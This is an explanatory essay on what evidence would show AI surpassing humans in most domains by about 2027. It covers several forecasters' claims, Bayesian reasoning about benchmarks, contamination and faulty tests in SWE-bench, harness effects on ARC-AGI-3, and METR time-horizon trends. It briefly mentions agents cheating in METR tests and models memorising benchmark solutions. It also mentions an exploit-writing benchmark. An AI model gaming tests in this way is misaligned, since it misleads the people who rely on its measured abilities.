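# What would count as evidence that AI will soon surpass humans in most domains

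## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Its most prominent products today are large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some people who build these models expect them to surpass humans in most domains by about the end of 2027. Other forecasters expect this to happen decades later. They disagree partly about the technology itself and partly about what the claim means, because "surpass", "humans" and "most domains" can each mean several things.

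A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. A *multimodal model* takes in or produces images, audio or video as well as text. An *agent* is a model that works in a loop, using tools or a computer to pursue a goal over many steps. Its *harness* is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The same model can succeed in a good harness and fail in a poor one, so an agent's results depend on both the model and the harness.

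Researchers compare AI systems on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is of little use for comparing a system with people without a *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Most measured progress is in text, code and mathematics, where many tasks are *verifiable*: anyone can check the result easily and objectively, as with a sum or a program that comes with tests. A claim about most domains also has to cover work that can't be checked this way, such as writing an engaging novel or designing a house that is pleasant to live in.

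### What the forecasters have said

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave the claim its best-known wording at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. Windows Central quotes him as saying he did not know whether AI systems would be "better than almost all humans at almost everything" by 2027. He thought it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". He said they would only "eventually" beat all humans at everything, "even robotics". Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* gives his range as two to three years, which means early 2027 to early 2028.

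Amodei's written definition is much more demanding than the Davos sentence. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use every interface available to a remote worker, including text, video, mouse and keyboard, with more skill than the most capable humans in the world. It works alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification where a smart employee would. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or a shared one. Amodei thinks such a system could be one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. The essay's boldest claim, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlights, is that if the exponential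 progress continues, which he grants is not certain, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years at most.

Amodei (2026) stated the condition more exactly in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the observed regularity that models improve predictably as developers add computing power, hold "for only a year or two longer". The Davos range and the January 2026 range both run from about January 2027 to January 2028, and the June range runs from June 2027 to June 2028. The predicted date has therefore slipped by about five months in a year and a half, although the Davos prediction used a different bar for AI from the essays.

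In his autumn essays, Amodei writes more about the present. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he holds that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was writing that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". That could be true even if AI had not yet surpassed humans in most domains, so it is a weaker claim than the Davos sentence.

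Anthropic has predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI at or above human level across the board, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers how to check this prediction. Its author expects it to be "clearly falsified by the middle of 2027", but still expects very impressive systems by early 2027. Those systems might make research engineering inside the leading companies about twice as fast, and succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day. The post also notes that it is unclear what probability Anthropic assigns to the prediction, since only some of its statements suggest it thinks the prediction is more likely than not to come true, and that outsiders may have to wait to judge the prediction if a company keeps its most powerful models in-house.

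Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote on X on 31 August 2026 that he expected AI to be superhuman by the end of 2027 at "anything digital", meaning anything that "doesn't require shaping atoms" (Raj, 2026, *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*). About three weeks later, in a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, he did not repeat the limit to digital work and wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, notes that it is unclear what beating a field means. Chollet had been writing about the sciences, so Musk may have meant only scientific fields. In 2024, Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025, which has now passed.

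Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, is more exact about which humans AI would surpass. He spoke to the non-profit Palisade Research in an interview published on 15 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become* (2026). Indulgexpress' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?* quotes him defining "broadly superhuman AI" as AI "as good as or better than the best expert at almost every field", and his examples include filmmaking and politics. People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027* reports that he expects it in "something like 1.3 years", or "like end of 2027", and that this is his personal forecast, not Anthropic's position. The two figures differ slightly, since 1.3 years from publication is March 2028, but he may have spoken in September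 or simply rounded. Lin also used the interview to ask AI companies to cut their pace of research to a quarter, which makes it less likely that he was promoting Anthropic's shares, which began trading four days after the interview appeared.

### Five things to fix before a test

Nobody could test any of these sentences without first specifying which domains count and how to count them, which humans the AI must beat, how reliably, at what cost and speed, and with how much human help. An architect's work shows how much each choice can change the result.

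An architect talks to clients, sketches, draws plans, checks them against building rules, estimates costs and walks round the site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her job has twenty tasks and a model does eighteen of them better than she does. AI has then surpassed her in 90% of her work if we count tasks. If the other two tasks fill half her week, the figure is 50% by hours. It is zero if we count occupations, because the client still has to hire her.

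Musk's boundary arguably makes a site visit digital work, because looking at a damp wall shapes no atoms and a builder with a phone could show the wall to a model. Amodei's definition clearly covers the visit, since his system can watch videos and give directions to humans. If site visits count, the claim covers nearly all of architecture, and whether it is true depends heavily on how well models understand plans, photographs and video.

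Outperforming "almost all humans" is a very easy standard for skilled work. Far fewer than one person in a hundred is an architect, so a model that designed houses better than 99% of humanity could still design them worse than every architect alive. The same goes for surgery or any other craft that few people learn. The Davos sentence could literally come true even if every professional remained better than AI in her own field. It is hard to believe that Amodei meant this, and his Nobel Prize standard rules it out. A client would learn far more from a comparison with the median architect. Lin's standard is higher still, because the model would have to match the best living architect and the best person in almost every other field. The result would also depend on the test conditions, since an architect alone in an exam room for two hours is a weaker opponent than the same architect with her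 software, her colleagues and a month.

Reliability matters too. The drawings for a modest building might contain 200 decisions that could each go badly wrong (again an invented number). If a model gets each one right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At 99.9% per decision, the chance is about 82%. Both models would look nearly perfect on a benchmark that scored one decision at a time. Human architects make mistakes as well, so the fair standard is their own rate of serious error after the usual checks, which someone would have to measure. One popular measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. That success rate is usually 50%, and a client would want a higher one for the design of a staircase.

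The forecasts don't mention cost. A model that designs a better house than an architect for ten times her fee has surpassed her as a designer, but she keeps her clients, while a model that designs slightly worse houses for a hundredth of her fee may take those clients, though it beats her only on price. Speed also complicates the comparison. A model working at 100 times human speed can draw up a hundred schemes in the time she needs for one, so the tester has to decide whether to compare her scheme with the best of the hundred or with a typical one.

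Choosing the best of a hundred schemes requires architectural judgment, so whoever chooses is doing part of the job. So is a person who divides the project into steps that the model can manage, or who notices that the stairs end at a wall. Amodei lets his system ask for clarification, which seems right, because an architect also asks her client how many bedrooms he wants. But if another architect corrects the work, the test measures a team. Where the law requires a licensed person to sign the plans, the signature should not count as help, because it assigns responsibility for the building and doesn't affect whether the model could have drawn the plans.

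The forecasts fix only some of this:

| Forecast | Domains | Humans to beat | Reliability | Cost and speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei at Davos, January 2025 | "Almost everything", with robotics later | Almost all | Open | Open | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Most relevant fields, and all remote work | Nobel Prize winners; the most capable people | Open | 10 to 100 times human speed; cost open | Clarifying questions only |
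| Musk, August 2026 | Everything digital | "Superhuman", with no group named | Open | Open | Open |
| Lin, November 2026 | Almost every field | The best expert | Open | Open | Open |

None of them sets a standard of reliability, which is one of the first things anyone commissioning a building would ask about. Someone who wants to test the claim has to fill in the gaps. Under a moderate version, an agent in most computer-based occupations could take the same brief as a competent professional and deliver the complete job without expert help. Qualified judges would rate the result at least as good as the professional's, serious failures would be no more frequent, and the cost would be no higher. A strong version would compare the agent with the best person in the field instead. Musk's "all fields", read literally, also includes manual work. If the strong version fails at the end of 2027, the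 moderate one may still hold, and a model that outperforms the average architect does not yet prove Lin right.

### Two definitions, 69 years apart

A forecast can depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In its surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asks about *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which machines outperform humans at every task, and about *full automation of labor*, which concerns whole occupations. The median answers in 2023 were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND. In the previous year's survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164, so the gap between the two had shrunk from 104 years but was still 69 years.

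Sarma and colleagues explain the gap between the survey's dates for tasks and occupations by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. (RAND discloses that language models did the primary drafting of their review, under researchers who directed, checked and revised it.) This explanation is open to doubt because, as people usually quote the survey, both questions ask when unaided machines could do the work better and more cheaply than human workers, and both tell respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. If those quotations are right, the two dates should be close together, since an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. Perhaps "task" made respondents think of drawing a building plan and "occupation" of an architect whom clients trust, or perhaps many answered about adoption anyway. In either case, the medians partly reflect the wording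 of the question, and Sarma and colleagues note that framing shifts the answers by ten to 15 years even within one definition.

By comparison, Musk's date of 2027 and the survey's 2047 are only 20 years apart. Forecasters who give those two dates may disagree less about machines than the gap suggests, if one means every task and the other means only work at a screen. The survey is also three years old. Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power fall in the 2030s, according to the same review.

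The difference between capability and deployment matters especially for Lin's forecast. He expects "a large gap" between the time when AI could replace all humans in all roles and the time when it does, and Indulgexpress gives his reason: "There aren't enough robots yet." Full employment among architects in January 2028 would therefore be consistent with his forecast. The forecast would be refuted if the best architects still beat AI in a fair contest and the same happened in many other fields.

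Differences in definition explain only part of the dispute. Sarma and colleagues find that people who use the same definitions, have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data still often reach very different conclusions about when such systems will arrive.

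## What makes a result strong or weak evidence?

Two forecasters can see the same result and draw opposite conclusions from it. Often they disagree about how likely the result would have been if the claim were false, and neither has put a number on it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, requires that number. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

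odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the moderate version of the claim, that agents will soon do complete jobs in most computer-based occupations as well as competent professionals. (The numbers here are invented.) Her odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A new model then sets a record on a well-known coding benchmark. Records fall every few months, so she thinks this one had a 90% chance if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises her odds to 0.375 and her probability to 27%.

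Now suppose she sees a different result. Agents do a varied set of commercial jobs that nobody has published, and clients who don't know who did the work mostly prefer the agents' versions. She would have given this result a 0.5 chance if the claim is true and a 0.05 chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 10, so her odds rise to 2.5 and her probability to 71%.

| Observation | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
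|---|---|---|---|---|
| New coding record | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| No new coding record | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Agents win the client trial | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| Agents don't win the client trial | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 12% |
| Agents win a badly run client trial | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 29% |

The coding record is only slight evidence for the claim, but its absence would count against the claim more than a lost trial would, because almost anyone who believed the claim would have expected the record. In the last row, the testers were careless. Some of the jobs may have leaked into the training data, or an engineer may have quietly fixed the worst mistakes. The agents could then win fairly often even if they lacked the ability, so the same win raises her estimate from 20% to only 29%.

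### Results that share a cause

We can multiply the likelihood ratios of several results only if the results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Three such results with a ratio of 10 each would multiply to 1,000, which would take her from 20% to 99.6%. High scores in competition mathematics, programming contests and formal proofs are not independent in this way, because developers can train a model for all three by letting it attempt many problems and rewarding the answers that a computer can confirm are correct. Once this has worked for mathematics, we should expect it to work for programming and proofs, even if it never produces a model that can write a good novel.

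So she needs a new likelihood ratio for the second result, given the first. If the second result now has a 0.9 chance of occurring when the claim is true and a 0.8 chance when it is false, the ratio is about 1.1, and her probability rises from 71% to 74%. A third result of the same kind raises it to 76%. She would learn much more from one good result in a kind of work where this training method is hard to apply.

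Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several imperfect signals rather than relying on any single metric. That is good advice if the signals have different flaws, but ten coding benchmarks that all draw on public code can mislead in the same direction.

### Choosing what to watch for

A forecaster also needs to know which results are worth waiting for. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding them, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conditional Trees*. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of some distant outcome, then for events that would change this probability a lot and are at least 10% likely to happen by an earlier date. The expert picks the best event and gives a new probability for the outcome, assuming that event happens. The interviewer and expert repeat this for later dates, building a *conditional tree* of events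 with a probability at the end of each branch. Researchers turn the events into precise questions, and other forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how much it would change their forecast of the outcome.

The method ranks the questions by their *value of information*, which is the amount of uncertainty that the answer should remove on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it as

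value of information = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀)

where p is the current probability of the outcome, q is the chance that the answer is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the outcome after a yes and after a no. H measures uncertainty: H(x) = −x·log₂x − (1 − x)·log₂(1 − x), which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%.

In the example above, learning whether the coding record falls should remove about 7.5% of the reader's uncertainty, and learning who wins the client trial should remove about 21%. A far more dramatic event might have a 1% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 0.01% chance if it is false. Its likelihood ratio is 100, so seeing it happen would raise her probability for the claim to 96%. But it will almost certainly not happen whether the claim is true or false, so waiting for it should remove only 0.6% of her uncertainty. The likelihood ratio alone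 doesn't account for how probable the event is.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term forecasts, and produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged a selection of them. Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The sample is tiny, and a single strong opinion could raise a question's ranking. For every question, at least one respondent would learn little or nothing from the answer.

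The ranking is of little use for the claim about surpassing humans, because the distant outcome in the study was human extinction from AI by 2100. A popular question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence removed only 0.14% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, but it would come close to settling a dispute about ability. The method does carry over, including its treatment of overlapping signs. McCaslin and colleagues had the superforecasters judge all sixteen combinations of yes and no for the four leading questions, since separate judgments can't show whether two signs reinforce or repeat each other. They also measured separately how far an answer would bring two opponents together, because both may learn a lot from it and still disagree just as much.

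AI models have trouble finding good questions. Dai and colleagues asked eight models to propose intermediate questions for 293 events on a prediction market, a site where people bet on what will happen. They measured how far the market price moved when the answer to each question became known. The more capable models did better, but even the best only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing.

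### Contaminated questions and faulty tests

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The clearest recent case involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request for public Python software. A model is given the report or request and the code as it stood at the time, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

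OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required details the problem hadn't specified. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

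A model that remembered the original solution would pass the tests, and OpenAI found many signs of memorization. It had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning showed that it remembered the release notes for a later version of the software, which described the feature the tests required.

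The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set (82 of 500), so an excellent programmer with no memory of the solutions might score only about 84%. A score of 95% would therefore have been better evidence of memory than of skill. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming, which goes a little beyond its evidence, since the audit includes no estimate of how many points contamination added.

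OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic problems, but withdrew the advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken problems, and human engineers found 249. Some tests were again too strict, which lowers scores, but others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass, which raises them.

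The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers are right that 34.1% of the problems are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so at least 14 points of the final score came from broken problems. But even if the best model passed every broken problem, it must also have passed sound problems worth at least 46 points. The leading model eight months earlier got at most 23 points from sound problems, so broken problems can't explain the whole rise. Contamination might explain more of it, though OpenAI's earlier audit found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory.

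Testing models on a new version of a benchmark is a more direct check for contamination. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's flagship model, reports that Astra scored 100% on it and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a version from weaknesses found in the preceding three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The new problems may be harder, so the drop doesn't measure contamination precisely. Still, 39% on recent problems is much better evidence of ability than 100% on old ones. Astra also found two previously unknown weaknesses during the test.

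Scores can also rise in other ways without the ability being tested. An agent may cheat, as some did in tests by the research group METR, or a model may not need the image to answer a question about it. When an AI model grades other models' work, it may rate a wrong answer above the right one.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out each game's rules and goal by trial and error, and scores higher for using fewer actions. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, does not publicly release the games it uses for official scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness.

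In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it grows too long. The choice of harness mattered more than reasoning effort. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

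Neither harness contains the solutions, so the higher score is legitimate. Which score to use depends on the question. Someone asking whether AI can replace a remote worker should look at the best system a customer could use, including its harness. Measuring how much better Astra is than an earlier model requires running both in the same harness.

OpenAI's announcement compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and mentioned Astra's harness only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's launch coverage repeated the comparison without saying so. The fair comparison uses the standard harness for both, where Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

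Companies can also report selectively before anyone outside sees a result. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best result. (Their reference list cites an unrelated paper on human cognition for this study.) If twenty equally good variants each have an expected score of 50%, and luck alone gives a standard deviation of two points, the best will typically score nearly 54%.

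### Which humans did the model beat?

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline comes from roughly 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for experience or skill at puzzles. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. This makes it a little harder to beat than a median over everyone who tried, but beating it does not mean Astra has beaten people who are good at such games.

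The foundation also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the foundation's game records that the average tester would score about 48%. (The score counts efficiency as well as success, so this doesn't mean that the average tester solved half the games.) By that estimate, Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness beats the average tester. The same score can therefore look like failure or success, depending on whether it is compared with what some people can do or with what a typical person did in a 90-minute session.

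A baseline of ordinary people works for a game nobody has seen before, but it would be far too weak for skilled work such as architecture.

### Abilities that tests miss

A poor test can also hide an ability. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped settle old problems in mathematics, could barely play simple puzzle games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

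OpenAI benefits from higher scores, and another laboratory might see smaller gains from the same changes. But ARC Prize, which is outside OpenAI, later reported a large gain for Astra from the same kind of change.

Testing a model at only one effort setting can also badly underestimate its ability. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, even though the low-effort run cost more (about $38,000, against $26,000). It scored 35.2% with no reasoning at all, so its score did not rise steadily with effort.

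Poor tools make a failure weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the agents had a 0.5 chance of winning the client trial if the claim was true, and a loss lowered the reader's confidence in the claim from 20% to 12%. If poor tools cut that chance to 0.25, a loss lowers her confidence only to 16%. A failure counts for more when the testers have tried several harnesses and effort levels and let the developer suggest settings.

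### Can benchmarks bear on general intelligence at all?

Landgrebe and Smith think that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and that no benchmark score can show otherwise. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. In their view, computers can only run mathematical models, and nobody can build an adequate model of such a system, so no amount of computing power would help.

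The formal part of the argument concerns *ergodicity*. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over many rounds, a single player's wealth typically shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, so almost everyone ends up poor.

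A related weakness of machine learning is that a model's success on past examples guarantees success on new ones only if both come from the same distribution, which loosely means that the future resembles the past. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never satisfies this condition. A benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score can't show that the model will perform well when circumstances change.

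Landgrebe and Smith are right that nothing guarantees a system trained on past data will handle a future that differs from it, and that the usual theoretical replies don't provide such a guarantee. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can represent any continuous function on a bounded domain, but not that training will find the right one. Still, the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that these systems will fail. People also learn from a past that differs from their future, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that brains respond well to new situations without preparation.

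AI could outperform people in most domains even if general intelligence in Landgrebe and Smith's sense is impossible. They argue that nobody can model a brain, because a full simulation would need the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. But AI doesn't have to reproduce a brain to surpass people. Chess programs beat every human player without simulating one, and to surpass an architect, an agent only has to produce better buildings.

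The gamble also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's argument. It is non-ergodic, but its rules never change, so a simple program could learn the odds from past rounds and work out how much to stake. They fairly say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But then the real obstacle is how much the world changes and how well a model adapts, both of which are matters of degree that people can test.

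Their discussion of benchmarks is partly out of date. They find it striking that scores were above 70% on SWE-bench Verified but about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, though they grant that Pro is harder. They don't mention that the best score on Pro reached 80.3% within eight months, or that OpenAI has since found Pro faulty too.

By Bayes' rule, a score has no bearing on the claim only if its likelihood ratio is 1, meaning the score is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Contamination and faulty tests push the ratio towards 1, and for some old benchmarks it may be very close. Landgrebe and Smith don't show that it is 1 for every benchmark, and they concede that models keep improving on tests that resist contamination, though more modestly. They also concede that the failures of particular benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

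Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail if testers keep writing new problems and withhold them from training. They argue that machines can't handle sequences of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) that weren't in their training data. Read literally, this is already false, since Astra did well on unfamiliar games and attacked software weaknesses that had become known only in the previous three months. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they mean a different kind of novelty. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and closed goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. A fairer test of the prediction would give agents months of real work in which clients change their minds, the rules change and nobody has written down the right answer.

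## How fast are measured abilities rising, and in which domains?

A trial of that kind would take months, so most forecasters work from trends in existing tests. The most influential trend is the growth of the time horizon, which METR publishes as a graph. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

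### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. It is usually quoted as the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates, mostly from experts.

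METR then puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on every task. Software and human reviewers search the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are zero at 50%, and about 1.39 at 80%, where success is four times as likely as failure. METR assumes that they fall by the same amount each time the task doubles in length:

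ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success follows an S-shaped *logistic curve* when plotted against the logarithm of task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of about 0.6 for the software and research tasks.

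The length of these tasks predicts fairly well whether agents will succeed, because long tasks require many steps in a row. According to METR's summary of the original paper, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

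METR timed contractors who had never seen the projects they worked on, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### What happens at higher reliability

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If we take 16 hours as the value and 0.6 as the slope, we can use the formula to estimate its 80% horizon. An 80% success rate means log-odds of 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours. This gives about 3.2 hours, close to the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured.

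At 99%, the log-odds are 4.6, and the task must be 7.66 doublings shorter. The horizon falls to about 5 minutes.

The 5-minute figure is sensitive to the curve's slope and shape because it lies so far from the middle. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a similar estimate for an earlier model. Going from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds of success and cut that model's horizon to a quarter, so Epoch concluded that the 99% horizon should be about 100 times shorter than the 50% one. That ratio implies a slope of 0.69, which would give Mythos Preview a 99% horizon of nearly 10 minutes. Another curve, which METR attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord, assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. It gives about 14 minutes at 99%, but predicts 5.2 hours at 80%, well above the measured value.

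METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. If a faulty test made one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 99% of the time.

Still, all three estimates are in minutes, while the model's headline figure is 16 hours. This matters for the moderate version of the claim, which requires agents to fail no more often than competent professionals. Professionals' failure rate on similar tasks in their own jobs is hard to establish, and METR's data don't show it. According to Epoch AI, METR's human testers completed only about half of the hour-long tasks they tried, but many failures had causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded people for giving up early and moving on.

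### Where the trend leads by the end of 2027

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, on which the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from 16 hours at the end of March 2026, these rates lead to very different places by the end of 2027:

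| Doubling time | Doublings in 21 months | 50% horizon | In 40-hour weeks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.0 | 128 hours | 3 | 26 hours |
| 131 days | 4.9 | 470 hours | 12 | 95 hours |
| 4 months | 5.3 | 610 hours | 15 | 120 hours |
| 89 days | 7.2 | 2,300 hours | 58 | 470 hours |

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so at the fastest rate an agent would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person more than a year. At the slowest rate, it would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person three weeks. That would still be a great achievement, but many projects that a company gives its senior staff take longer.

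Recent growth is closer to the fast end. The best model in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours about a year later. That is a doubling about every three months, though the two figures come from different versions of the task set.

The choice of tasks has a large effect on the measured rate of progress. On METR's old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR changed the tasks and testing software, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Progress therefore looked faster, although the models had not changed.

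The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve in place of a straight line. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024, before the best models reached an hour, but not the growth from one hour to 16, which lies outside the flat region.

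Long tasks may also require something that short ones don't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an older comparison on machine-learning research tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when given two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when given 32. Today's agents are far better, but the comparison shows that a lead on short tasks doesn't guarantee a lead on long ones.

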